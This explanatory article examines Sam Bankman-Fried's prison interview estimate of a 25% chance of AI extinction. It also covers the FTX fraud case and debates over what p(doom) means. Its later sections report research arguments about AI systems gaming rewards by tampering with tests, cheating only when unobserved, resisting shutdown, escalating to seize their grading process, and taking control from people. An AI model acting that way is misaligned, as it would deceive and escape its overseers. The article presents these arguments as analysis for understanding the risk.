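# Sam Bankman-Fried's 25% estimate of AI extinction risk

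## Who Sam Bankman-Fried is and how the interview came about

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said in an interview published on 20 November 2026 that the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will end humanity is "somewhere in the 25% range", the Indian business newspaper Mint reported. He spoke by telephone from a federal prison in California to Eli Goldfine, the 14-year-old host of the podcast The Supercycle.

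Bankman-Fried is best known for a multibillion-dollar fraud, which he denies. He is not an AI researcher, and his connection with AI is financial. Before his company failed in 2022, he funded the FTX Future Fund, which made grants for work on AI risk and other causes, and he made a large early investment in Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models.

### FTX and Alameda Research

Bankman-Fried, now 34, ran two companies. Alameda Research, which started in 2017, was a hedge fund and trading firm that dealt in cryptocurrency, partly through arbitrage (buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is more expensive). FTX, which started in 2019, was an exchange where customers bought and sold Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, borrowed money and traded derivatives. By 2022 its customers were trading around $10 to $15 billion a day.

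*U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the appeals court opinion that upheld the conviction, describes the relationship between FTX and Alameda. An appeals court reads the trial evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, so the account is the one the jury accepted, and Bankman-Fried disputes parts of it. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, meaning it stood ready to buy and sell at quoted prices so that other customers had someone to trade with. In return, FTX gave Alameda a substantial line of credit and let it carry a negative balance.

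An exchange might lend to its market maker, but FTX let Alameda borrow with almost no limit. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written "special privileges" into the exchange's code that gave Alameda a $65 billion credit line. Some of the money that customers thought they were depositing with FTX went straight into Alameda's bank account. According to evidence at trial, Bankman-Fried used customers' money to cover Alameda's losses, make investments, buy property and pay for political contributions. Caroline Ellison, a former chief executive of Alameda, testified that he had told her to repay Alameda's lenders with customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. In public, he kept saying that customers' funds were safe.

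The arrangement could last only while customers left most of their money where it was. Cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022, and Alameda's net asset value (what it owned less what it owed) dropped from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to around $10 billion in June 2022. Lenders began to call in their loans. On 2 November a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw. In Mother Jones' *Sam Bankman-Fried recounts FTX's collapse* (2026), Tareq Morad, a Canadian investor, remembered checking his withdrawal repeatedly through the evening and finding it still pending. On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy, with a new chief executive replacing Bankman-Fried. The Future Fund's staff all resigned, as 80,000 Hours (2022), a careers organisation within the effective altruism movement, noted in a new introduction to its earlier interview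 with Bankman-Fried.

### The conviction, the appeals and the campaign for a pardon

Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried in December 2022. After a four-week trial in New York in autumn 2023, a jury convicted him on all seven counts: two of wire fraud (fraud using electronic communications) and five of conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). He also found that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury at trial. Bankman-Fried is scheduled for release in 2043, according to Mint.

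At his trial and since, he has argued that the money existed. He told the jury he had believed that Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by about $10 billion, even counting the $8 billion it owed FTX, so that FTX could always have repaid its customers. He was famous for estimating probabilities, but FTX had no dedicated risk management team, which he called by far the biggest of the mistakes he admitted.

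Customers eventually got money back, which has kept the argument going. In Fox Business' *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview*, Bankman-Fried put the repayments at about 170% of deposits. The bankruptcy estate's figures are lower, at roughly 118%, with higher percentages for some classes of claims. Both percentages make the outcome look better than it was, because the estate valued each claim at the prices of November 2022, when the market was near its low. A customer who had held one bitcoin on FTX received its cash value from that month plus some extra, and missed the whole of the later rise.

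So far the courts have ruled that repayment does not matter in law. Kaplan excluded evidence of what Bankman-Fried's investments were later worth, reasoning that the crime was complete once the customers' money had moved. In 2025 the Supreme Court held, in an unrelated case, *Kousisis v. United States*, that using a material lie to get someone to hand over money is fraud whether or not the liar means to leave the victim poorer. On 12 June 2026 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Manhattan relied on that decision in upholding Bankman-Fried's conviction. The panel also rejected his challenge to the forfeiture, Courthouse News reported.

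He then petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 September. According to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026), his lawyers make two arguments. The first is that if losses are irrelevant to guilt, the trial judge should not have let prosecutors suggest huge losses while stopping the defence from showing that customers got their money back. The second is that an $11 billion forfeiture breaks the constitutional ban on excessive fines. The complaint about evidence has some force, since a fact that is irrelevant should be irrelevant for both sides. Parker answered that, apart from any loss, the bankruptcies showed that the money was not where Bankman-Fried had said it was, which bore directly on whether he had knowingly deceived people. In September The Block expected the justices to decide before the end of the year whether to take the case.

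A presidential pardon could also free Bankman-Fried. In early 2025 he spoke to the New York Sun, posted repeatedly on X and gave the broadcaster Tucker Carlson a video interview without the prison's authorisation. Reporters at Fortune (2025) saw this as an apparent attempt to win President Trump's favour. He applied for a pardon in June 2026, the same week he lost his appeal, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). A pardon looks unlikely. When Fox Business asked the White House, officials pointed to the president's earlier statements that he was not considering one, and in July the Senate unanimously passed a resolution against it.

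Bankman-Fried gave another interview from the same prison on 20 October, a month before the Goldfine interview came out. The Economist's *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts* is based on it. He maintained that FTX had been "a legitimate and successful business" that suffered a run, and that his fault was not fighting the people who took it over. He declined to put a number on his chances of a reprieve, instead calling it "an uphill battle".

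Bankman-Fried has good reason to give interviews, because he wants clemency and a career after prison. According to *Krypto-Comeback?*, an article on the German cryptocurrency news site BTC-Echo, he told Goldfine that he would consider working in AI, cryptocurrency or finance, and that his reputation was extremely negative. It is less clear how these motives would affect his estimate of extinction risk, but they might raise it a little. He told The Economist that it would ease the general negativity somewhat if Anthropic helped to make AI safer, and his early backing of a safety-minded company looks wiser the more dangerous AI is. But he was already funding work on AI risk in 2022, before he was sentenced, so his concern did not begin in prison.

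### Effective altruism, expected value and p(doom)

Bankman-Fried's way of talking about AI comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and effort. For example, an effective altruist with $1,000 to donate would compare how many deaths it could prevent through malaria nets or another programme, and fund whichever prevented more. According to The Economist, many of Anthropic's founders share his commitment to the movement.

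Comparisons of this kind often rest on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A coin flip that pays $100 on heads and costs $60 on tails has an expected value of $20 (half of $100 minus half of $60), so someone who goes by expected value alone will accept it. The same arithmetic gives great weight to unlikely disasters, since a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss can still be a large number. This is much of why people in the movement worried about AI when it seemed a remote concern to almost everyone else.

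Bankman-Fried took the method further than most. He explained his tolerance for risk to Nate Silver, a statistician and writer on forecasting, with an analogy about missing flights. The usual point of that example is that a traveller who never misses a flight wastes too many hours in airports. If arriving an hour later adds a 5% chance of a ten-hour delay, the traveller saves an hour and loses only half an hour on average. Silver was unimpressed by how he applied the idea, and told Fortune (2024) that "Sam is actually not a very good calculator of odds". In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), an interview from January of that year, the economist Tyler Cowen questioned him on the philosophy behind this approach, Benthamite utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness.

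The question Goldfine asked Bankman-Fried is nicknamed p(doom), meaning the probability a person assigns to AI leading to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, a podcast about this risk, regularly asks "What's your p(doom)?" on the show. Shapira (2026) gave his own as 50% in *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air*.

The nickname is ambiguous because "doom" has no fixed meaning. Some speakers mean only human extinction. Others mean existential catastrophe, which also includes any permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become, such as a future in which people survive but AI systems permanently hold all the power. Someone who thinks such a future is likely will give a much higher number under the broad meaning than under the narrow one, without changing his mind. Bankman-Fried's own figure moved in this way during the interview.

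### Six phone calls from Lompoc

Goldfine interviewed Bankman-Fried for The Supercycle over six telephone calls totaling about 90 minutes, while Bankman-Fried was in the federal prison at Lompoc, California. Goldfine recorded the calls at the studio of Shapira, who had once had him as a podcast guest and who also ran the finished interview on Doom Debates. According to Mint, the calls took place on a weekend, apparently the one before the release, and ahead of Anthropic's expected stock market listing, which gave Goldfine a reason to ask what the company was worth. The interview came out on a Friday. Business Insider had already obtained a recording, and much of the press coverage of the 25% figure derives from its report.

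The interview took ninety minutes over six calls, or about 15 minutes per call. That left little time for AI risk, which shared the calls with prison life, prediction markets, books and the question of what Bankman-Fried would do if he were 14 again. In the Doom Debates version, the chapter on his p(doom) lasts about ten minutes. Later chapters cover a hypothetical coin flip that could end the world, slowing AI down and what helps AI safety, so his explanation of the 25% estimate is spread over more than half an hour.

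The interview went ahead on condition that it avoid relitigating the trial, according to a post on the newsletter yearofbach. The condition is understandable and probably did little harm to the discussion of AI. But it meant that nobody put the evidence from the trial to Bankman-Fried when he talked about running FTX and whether it had been worth it. The interview was also not a good setting for asking how far his record with other people's money should count against his judgement of risk. The writer for BTC-Echo heard no remorse in what he said.

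Bankman-Fried's knowledge of AI may also be out of date, because he has been in custody since 2023, for most of the time that AI chatbots and agents have been in general use. When Goldfine asked about his plans after prison, he declined to give details, citing the lack of information inside. Some of that isolation seems to be his own choice. Longreads, in its notice of a long profile by the journalist Simon van Zuylen-Wood, describes him finding ways to shut out reminders of the outside world, which he called "cracks in the blinds". He can still follow some news, and he knew enough about Anthropic to discuss its valuation. But he has presumably had little or no chance to use recent models, and AI had changed a great deal by the time he gave his estimate.

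## What he was asked and what he answered

Bankman-Fried gave his estimate about forty minutes into the interview, after he and Goldfine had talked about Anthropic, effective altruism and the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). "I would say, like, less than 50%, more than 10%," he told Goldfine. "You know, somewhere in the 25% range." Dellinger (2026) quoted this answer in *Sam Bankman-Fried Says AI Has 25% Chance of Ending Humanity*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo. Mint also quoted it in *Sam Bankman-Fried says AI has 25% chance of destroying humanity*, which drew on Business Insider's report of the recording. The Supercycle published a full transcript, but the two news articles paraphrased the question differently.

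According to Mint, Goldfine asked about the chances of AI causing human extinction. According to Dellinger, he asked about AI's potential to pose an existential threat. Shapira, in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s P(Doom) REVEALED!*, titled the chapter "SBF, What's Your P(Doom)?", after his show's regular question. These differences in wording affect what a probability estimate means. Extinction is fairly definite, but AI could pose an existential threat, taken literally, without ever causing extinction, so a person could be certain of the threat and still think extinction unlikely. Anyone who gives a p(doom) has to decide what doom means, which Bankman-Fried went on to do.

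He gave a range of 10% to 50%, with 25% as his central figure. Bettors often think in odds, the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10%, 1 to 3 at 25% and 1 to 1 at 50%. Each step triples the odds, so 25% is exactly halfway on that scale, although the ordinary average of 10% and 50% is 30%. This may be a coincidence, since 25% is also a round number.

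His bounds are harder to interpret. A probability already expresses uncertainty, and someone deciding whether to take a bet needs only one number. When people put a range around a probability, they often mean that more thought or evidence could move them anywhere within it. On that reading, Bankman-Fried could have been persuaded to go as low as about 1 in 10 or as high as nearly an even chance. That range is wide, but it excludes both the view that the risk is negligible and the view that AI will probably wipe people out.

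### Uploading and the range from 20% to 60%

Bankman-Fried added that his estimate depended on the definition of a catastrophic event, and Mint reported that it ranged from 20% to 60%. He gave the example of a future in which people upload their brains and become digitally integrated with AI, which some would consider catastrophic and others would not.

Uploading is a hypothetical technology that would scan a brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working copy of it, with the person's memories and character. Philosophers disagree about whether the copy would be the same person or only a replica. If everyone uploaded and nobody kept a biological body, someone who thinks people survive uploading would conclude that nobody had died, while someone who thinks the copies are replicas would conclude that everybody had, even if the replicas were happy.

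The table below shows how one view of the future can produce both ends of his range. Its probabilities are illustrative, not Bankman-Fried's own.

| Outcome | Illustrative chance | If doom means that everyone dies | If doom also includes merging with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 20% | Counts | Counts |
| People upload their minds and merge with AI | 40% | Does not count | Counts |
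| People carry on in biological bodies | 40% | Does not count | Does not count |
| Resulting p(doom) | | 20% | 60% |

A forecaster with these beliefs could also give an answer between 20% and 60%. If *w* is the share of the merged futures that he regards as a loss, his p(doom) is 20% + (*w* × 40%). Setting *w* to one eighth gives 25%, which he might do if he thinks merging with AI is usually fine but makes an exception for, say, cases where people had no choice. The range would be the same if some of the extra 40 points came from other futures, such as those in which people stay alive and biological but AI systems hold all the power.

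Bankman-Fried's two ranges are inconsistent, because 60% is more than "less than 50%". He may have been talking loosely on a prison telephone and revising his answer as he went. Or his first answer may already have assumed a fairly narrow meaning of doom that left out most of the uploading, which would explain why 25% is so close to the bottom of the wider range. He hinted that he would be interested in uploading his own brain, though he noted that the specifics of the process would be important, so he probably does not regard uploading as the end of humanity.

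Other people firmly class this future as either a good outcome or extinction. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 blog post that merging with AI was "probably our best-case scenario". A year earlier he had told The New Yorker that the "full-on-crazy version" was uploading our brains into the cloud, and that he would love it. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* counts the same outcome as the extinction of our species, because nobody biologically human would remain. By that definition, Altman's good case and his bad case ("lights out for all of us") would both count toward p(doom). The criticism applies only to the full version of the merge, because the milder versions Altman also mentioned, such as electrodes in the brain or close friendship with a chatbot, would leave the species in place.

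The two ways of counting can give very different results even for one person's beliefs. Prakash Narayanan, who comments on AI news on X and co-hosts the podcast AI in the AM, debated Shapira in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He gave a 5% chance that by 2050 every human will have swapped a biological body for a silicon one, yet he put his p(doom) for the same year at "literally zero". Counted the Truthdig essayist's way, it would be at least 5%. Bankman-Fried's answer has the same structure with bigger numbers, but it is more useful because he volunteered that the figure depended on the definition.

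*Stop trusting the extinction math*, an issue of Shendruk's newsletter Not-Ship (2026), defines p(doom) more strictly, as the probability that AI will cause human extinction. This excludes futures in which people merely lose power or wealth. But Narayanan and the Truthdig essayist could both accept this definition and still disagree about whether humans are extinct in a world of uploaded people. To settle that, the definition would have to address uploads explicitly, for instance by counting any future in which no biological human is alive as extinction.

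### What a complete forecast would state

A forecast has to state the event, the date by which it would happen, and any assumption behind the probability, such as that someone builds AGI, before anyone can check it or compare it with another. Bankman-Fried only partly specified the event, and in the accounts by Dellinger, Mint and Shapira, he gave no deadline or condition for his estimate.

Two months earlier, in September 2026, Evan Hubinger had set off a public argument about p(doom) by posting on X that AI could kill all humans, with a chance of ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger is the head of alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the post and is impatient with the practice of giving such estimates ("why not just make up a number", he asks). But Hubinger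 named an event and a deadline, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported both in one sentence. Unlike Bankman-Fried, he gave no upper limit, so his figure is compatible with both 11% and 90%.

The two numbers alone are not enough to tell whether Bankman-Fried is more worried than Hubinger, because the comparison depends on the period he meant. If he meant a 25% chance within ten years, his figure is well above Hubinger's minimum, but if he meant within a hundred years, it could be well below. Assuming the same risk every year, a 25% chance over a century means a yearly risk *r* of about 0.3%, since (1 − *r*)^100 = 0.75. The chance of extinction in the first ten years is then only about 3%, less than a third of Hubinger's minimum. A 25% chance over a single decade needs a yearly risk of about 2.8%, ten times as much. Steady risk is a crude assumption, because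 the danger might be concentrated in the years when very powerful systems first appear, but the comparison would depend heavily on the deadline under almost any assumption.

He gave no date for extinction, but two of his remarks hint at his timescale. Dellinger reported that he told Goldfine AI would absorb parts of society "piece by piece" within five years. He also expected AI to become one of the core sectors of the economy within a decade, possibly the dominant one. Someone who expects change that fast is probably thinking of decades, not centuries, when he talks about extinction. But a society could hand much of its work to AI without anyone dying, so we can't infer a date from either remark.

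Bankman-Fried's estimate gave no date, so readers can each assume a different one, with no original to check it against. Even an explicit deadline can be misreported. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's post accurately but a few lines later describes it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, although the post's deadline, a decade from September 2026, falls in 2036.

The missing condition probably matters less in his case. To get the overall chance of catastrophe, a forecaster has to multiply the chance of catastrophe given AGI by the chance that AGI arrives, then add any risk from AI that falls short of AGI. For example, a person who gives an 80% chance of AGI this century, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, puts the overall risk from AGI at 20%. For someone who thinks AGI is already here, the conditional and overall chances are the same.

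Bankman-Fried may be close to that position. He told Goldfine that models already have a form of "general" intelligence, in that a person can ask them anything and get an answer "comparable to what you get from a smart, intelligent human". This is a lower standard than AGI in the usual sense, meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. A model could answer questions that well and still be unable to run a company or a laboratory for a year. If he doubts that AI will reach AGI, it matters whether his 25% allows for that doubt, but it hardly matters if he thinks AGI is only a matter of time.

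He also does not seem to have said whether his estimate accounted for what people might do about the risk. He and Goldfine discussed slowing AI down later in the interview, and a slowdown would presumably change the odds. A forecast meant as a prediction should average over the possible responses, including successful ones. Leaving them out, as a warning about the present course should, would normally give a higher estimate. Many people who give a p(doom) do not specify which kind of forecast they mean.

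Bankman-Fried gave The Economist no figure for his own chances of a reprieve, though that forecast would have been easier to specify than the one about AI. A presidential pardon, at least, is a clear event, the end of the president's term would serve as a deadline, and everyone would learn the result. But a man petitioning for mercy gains little by publishing his odds, and his refusal is not evidence that he took the AI question less seriously.

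### Headlines and reception

Most of this detail was missing from the headlines. Mint used "destroying humanity". Dellinger's article has two titles. The one for search engines and social media uses "Ending Humanity", and the jokier one on the page has Bankman-Fried telling a 14-year-old that there is a 25% chance "His Days Are Numbered". Shapira, introducing the interview to his subscribers, wrote of "an AI catastrophe somewhere around 25%" and added that the number changes a lot depending on what Bankman-Fried counts as doom.

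If Goldfine asked about extinction, as Mint reported, "destroying humanity" is a fair heading for the first answer. "Ending humanity" is about as good, and it happens to be usefully ambiguous, since a world of uploads might or might not count as the end of humanity. Neither phrase is fair to the whole answer, in which the figure could more than double under a broader definition. "Catastrophe" fits that qualification better, though on its own it might suggest a financial crash or a pandemic. Shapira's sentence is the most accurate of the four because it includes the warning about definitions.

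The line about numbered days is harmless enough as a joke, but it fits worst. It turns an estimate about the species into one about Goldfine's own death, which adds a deadline that Bankman-Fried did not give. Extinction would have to come within Goldfine's lifetime, and the idiom suggests that it would come soon.

The articles under the headlines also differ in how much of his answer they include. Mint reported the range of 20% to 60% and the uploading example. Dellinger mentioned only that there were many variables and differing opinions about what makes an event catastrophic, so his readers could learn that the figure was uncertain, but not that Bankman-Fried himself had gone as high as 60%.

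Dellinger treated the interview mainly as comedy. He compared the news to a sentence from Mad Libs, the party game in which players fill the gaps in a story with random words, and called effective altruism "not-technically-a-cult". He suggested that Bankman-Fried might expect AI overlords to sympathise with his "greater good" mindset. Dellinger's serious complaint was that a man who committed fraud for what he saw as good ends is a poor advertisement for effective altruists in the AI industry, and that people should ask them what they are willing to sacrifice. He did not argue that 25% was too high or too low. Much of the discussion of Hubinger's post in September had also been about the speaker. Axios reported that many people took the post for either a communications blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

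After reporting Bankman-Fried's claim that models have general intelligence, Dellinger joked that it was unclear how he could know this "unless his prison has a Claude subscription". The doubt is reasonable, because a prisoner cannot learn what a model is like to work with from news reports alone. Bankman-Fried's five-year forecast about society has the same problem, because it depends on how fast the models are improving and what they can already do unsupervised.

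On this particular claim, though, Narayanan goes further than Bankman-Fried. Narayanan, who follows AI closely for a living and can use whatever model he likes, thinks AI may already be smarter than any individual human. Access to the models probably would not have settled the figure for extinction either. Hubinger, who works at the company that makes Claude, puts the risk above 10% within a decade, while Narayanan puts it at zero by 2050. They disagree about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it, which using today's models is unlikely to resolve.

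If Bankman-Fried had watched recent models at work, he might have found them easier to direct than he feared, or more willing to ignore instructions. Either would be a reason to change the 20% at the bottom of his range. But people outside prison have no tested way of turning such observations into a probability of extinction either. As *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* says, these figures "are not the result of a validated model or method", and that applies to an Anthropic researcher's number as well as his. His point about definitions does not depend on the models. Whether an uploaded humanity has survived is a question about what people value and what a person is, and he could raise it from Lompoc as well as anyone else could.

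## The reasons he gives for the risk

Bankman-Fried told Goldfine that models which are already general will take over society piece by piece, and that what happens next depends on whether people and AI can manage a "peaceful coexistence". If they can't, in the words Dellinger quoted, "AI will just get bored of humanity and wipe it out". In the good outcome, according to Mint, AI systems work alongside people and speed up technological development while following human goals.

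In this account, AI systems take over more and more of society's work, and then they either get along with people or kill them. He did not explain in either article why a system that had been following human goals would stop, or how it could overcome eight billion people who wanted to live. Researchers who worry about extinction have worked mostly on those two problems. Their usual answer doesn't involve boredom, but a less famous line of research comes fairly close to his "piece by piece" idea.

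### Are models already general?

Current models pass Bankman-Fried's question-answering test for general intelligence, and in some subjects they do far better than a smart person. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, reports that an AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, less than two weeks after OpenAI started training it.

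But a system that is going to run parts of society, or seize them, also has to learn from its work. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argued that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects superintelligence by 2030, but he thinks it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. A new accountant who is mediocre in January may be very useful by June because she has learned which clients send their receipts late and which of her boss's instructions to take literally, while a model that cannot learn this way may still be making the same mistakes.

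Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. (This is the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, not the Prakash Narayanan who debated Shapira.) A task is verifiable if its result can be checked easily and reliably, as with a mathematical proof or a program that must pass a set of tests. Choosing a research question and deciding when the evidence is good enough are open-ended tasks. When Kapoor et al. had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers.

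The risk of extinction depends on whether these gaps close. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks they will close quickly once AI systems can do all of AI research, which he considers slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Kapoor and colleagues also take that possibility seriously, but they want to measure progress toward it on messy tasks, where the models are weakest.

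### Boredom and coexistence

Boredom is an odd motive for extermination. A person who gets bored of a hobby usually stops doing it and leaves the equipment alone. Even if an AI system could be bored, boredom would explain why it ignored people, but it would need some further reason to kill them.

Most researchers who fear extinction worry instead about a system whose goals have little to do with people, and which harms them because they are in the way or because it has another use for what they live on. A developer who drains a marsh to build flats harms the frogs without having any feelings about them. People might protect themselves from a system that could get bored of them by staying interesting, but that would not help against a system that is indifferent to them.

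Bankman-Fried may have meant "bored of humanity" as shorthand for an AI that no longer has any use for people, which would bring him much closer to the usual view. Taken literally, though, his version is open to an objection from Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford. In an interview with Claire Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he said the public fears that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and decide that humanity is infesting the earth, which he called "complete and absolute nonsense".

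Kaplan's objection works against any story in which AI turns on people out of resentment, disgust or boredom. It is much weaker against the usual argument, in which a system can harm people without being conscious or having any attitude toward them, just as a chess program can take a queen without hating its opponent.

"Peaceful coexistence" also assumes that AI is a separate party, since the phrase normally describes rival nations or neighbouring species. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise both utopian and dystopian visions for treating AI as something like a separate species. They compare it instead to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming participants in it. The comparison suits AI that people use as a tool, but it fits less well if companies run millions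 of agents that make plans, hold accounts and deal with one another. How far that goes depends partly on the companies and the governments that regulate them.

### How misalignment could lead to extinction

The usual argument for extinction risk starts from misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The argument has four parts, each with its own critics: training can produce such goals; a system with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off; a system far more capable than people could get its way; and people would not survive the result.

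**Training can produce goals that nobody chose.** Early AI researchers hoped to write intelligence down as rules that people could read and check. The writer Robert Wright explained in a conversation with Yascha Mounk, *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, that this approach lost out. Developers now train models instead. Roughly, they give a model a task, score the result and adjust the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, then repeat this many times. Nobody types in a goal, and the model ends up with whatever tendencies earned high scores.

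Training can go wrong when the score a model is rewarded for differs from what its developer intended. Suppose a developer wants a model to write working programs and rewards it when its code passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by writing good code or by tampering with the tests. If the developer doesn't notice the tampering, training strengthens both habits equally. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, expects models to learn by default to seek high scores and to carry the habit into the real world, especially if companies develop them in a hurry. The newsletter writer Zvi (2026) summarised his view this way in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

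An obvious reply is that current models mostly behave well. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated how reassuring that is as one of the main points in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel, who moderated, framed the issue as how future AIs will treat people they vastly outnumber and outthink, and how relevant it is that today's AIs "seem to be pretty nice". Their niceness is real evidence, because developers tried to train helpful models and mostly succeeded, which should surprise someone who thought training produced arbitrary goals.

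Good behaviour today is weaker evidence about the cases that matter most for extinction, because people have only seen the models while people were in charge. Zvi separates "mundane alignment", or good behaviour in everyday use, from alignment that holds when the stakes are highest. His example is OpenAI's Astra model. He rates it as substantially better aligned than its sibling Sol in the everyday sense, but he also says it will not cheat where it would expect to be caught. An honest model would look the same as one that cheats only when it is safe to, in every test that the tester can check. The two would behave differently once they were capable enough that nobody could catch them cheating. Good behaviour today should therefore lower one's estimate of the risk somewhat, but it can't replace a test under those conditions.

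Ben Goertzel, who helped to organise AGI research as a field, is hopeful for another reason. He told Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that a superintelligence might well converge on compassionate values even if it "starts off kind of nasty". If so, training would not have to get the goals right, since the system would improve them by itself. The orthogonality thesis holds instead that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal, and Goertzel calls it dishonest and misleading. But he admitted that he had tried to convince himself that convergence will happen and hadn't quite managed it, so it is a weak basis for hope.

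Almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this idea, usually called instrumental convergence, in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. A system that has to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switches it off. The same is true of a system that has to sell shoes. Neither has to value power or survival for its own sake.

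If a system can bring about any of *n* final outcomes, one of which is letting people switch it off, and each outcome is equally likely to be the one that best satisfies its goals, then it prefers to stay on with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. That is 90% for ten outcomes and 99% for a hundred. The more outcomes a system can bring about, the less likely it is that shutdown best satisfies a goal picked at random.

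The calculation's weak point is its assumption that goals are "picked at random". Developers try to shape a model's goals, and they can train it specifically to accept shutdown. The calculation describes what to expect if they fail to shape those goals, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are to fail.

The goals would also have to be far-reaching. Zvi describes how a small piece of cheating could grow. On a hard enough task, a system's best option might be to take over the process that grades it. If discovery would bring a hostile response, it might then compromise the whole company, and after that much more, to protect the first takeover. But he says this could stop early if the system got its reward and had no interest in further control, if the likely consequences deterred it, or if people noticed while they could still reverse the damage. Because a system that cares only about its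 current score has no reason to seek lasting control, the argument works only if the system cares about keeping its score, or something else, secure for a long time.

**People might be unable to control AI systems far more capable than they are.** Christiano thinks that within a year there may be AI systems so much better than humans at almost everything that people "would have very little chance of competing with them or controlling them". He expects this to happen as AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, which could speed up progress until ten years' worth happens in one.

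Erdil doubts that it will go so fast. He questions the software-only singularity, the idea that AI systems can keep making themselves much better with a fixed stock of computers and data, because each generation gets more out of the same resources. If the improvements run out early, or if they need new chips and real-world experiments, progress will be much slower. Erdil puts the chance of such a singularity in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Patel noticed that they agreed on more than he had expected, including that even the lower estimate is high enough to require a serious plan.

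Kapoor and colleagues expect human and organisational change, not capability alone, to set the pace at which AI transforms society. They criticise people who assume that a superintelligence would easily overcome every obstacle. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because even a well-designed drug can require five years of patient follow-up.

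This is a strong objection to forecasts of rapid economic change, but it may be weaker against the risk from a hostile system, which would act without regulatory approval. In Patel's summary (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano argues that people might be unable to control even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. But an AI system needs electricity and chips, and for now people run the power stations and factories. Until robots or willing humans could keep all of that going, a system that killed everyone would also shut itself down. That gives people some time and bargaining power, though a system that understood its position might wait until then.

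Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who found the kill switch for the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, does not believe superintelligence is physically possible, according to Shapira (2026), in *Top Cybersecurity Expert Calls AI Doomers “F\*\*king Stupid”*. So strong a claim is hard to defend. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if nothing built without those limits could outthink it.

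**People would not survive the result.** Losing control is not the same as dying. When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he does not think everyone will probably be dead by then. He claims that, unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control and misaligned AIs will be "running the show".

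What happens to people afterwards depends on what the AIs want, which nobody knows. They might kill people to remove a threat, or as a side effect of covering the land with solar panels and data centres. But a system that cared about people even slightly would have the resources to keep them alive, since feeding eight billion humans would take only a tiny part of what is available to a civilisation that could spread beyond Earth. Bankman-Fried's "wipe it out" leaves out this part of the argument, which distinguishes extinction from the broader catastrophes he included when he let his estimate rise.

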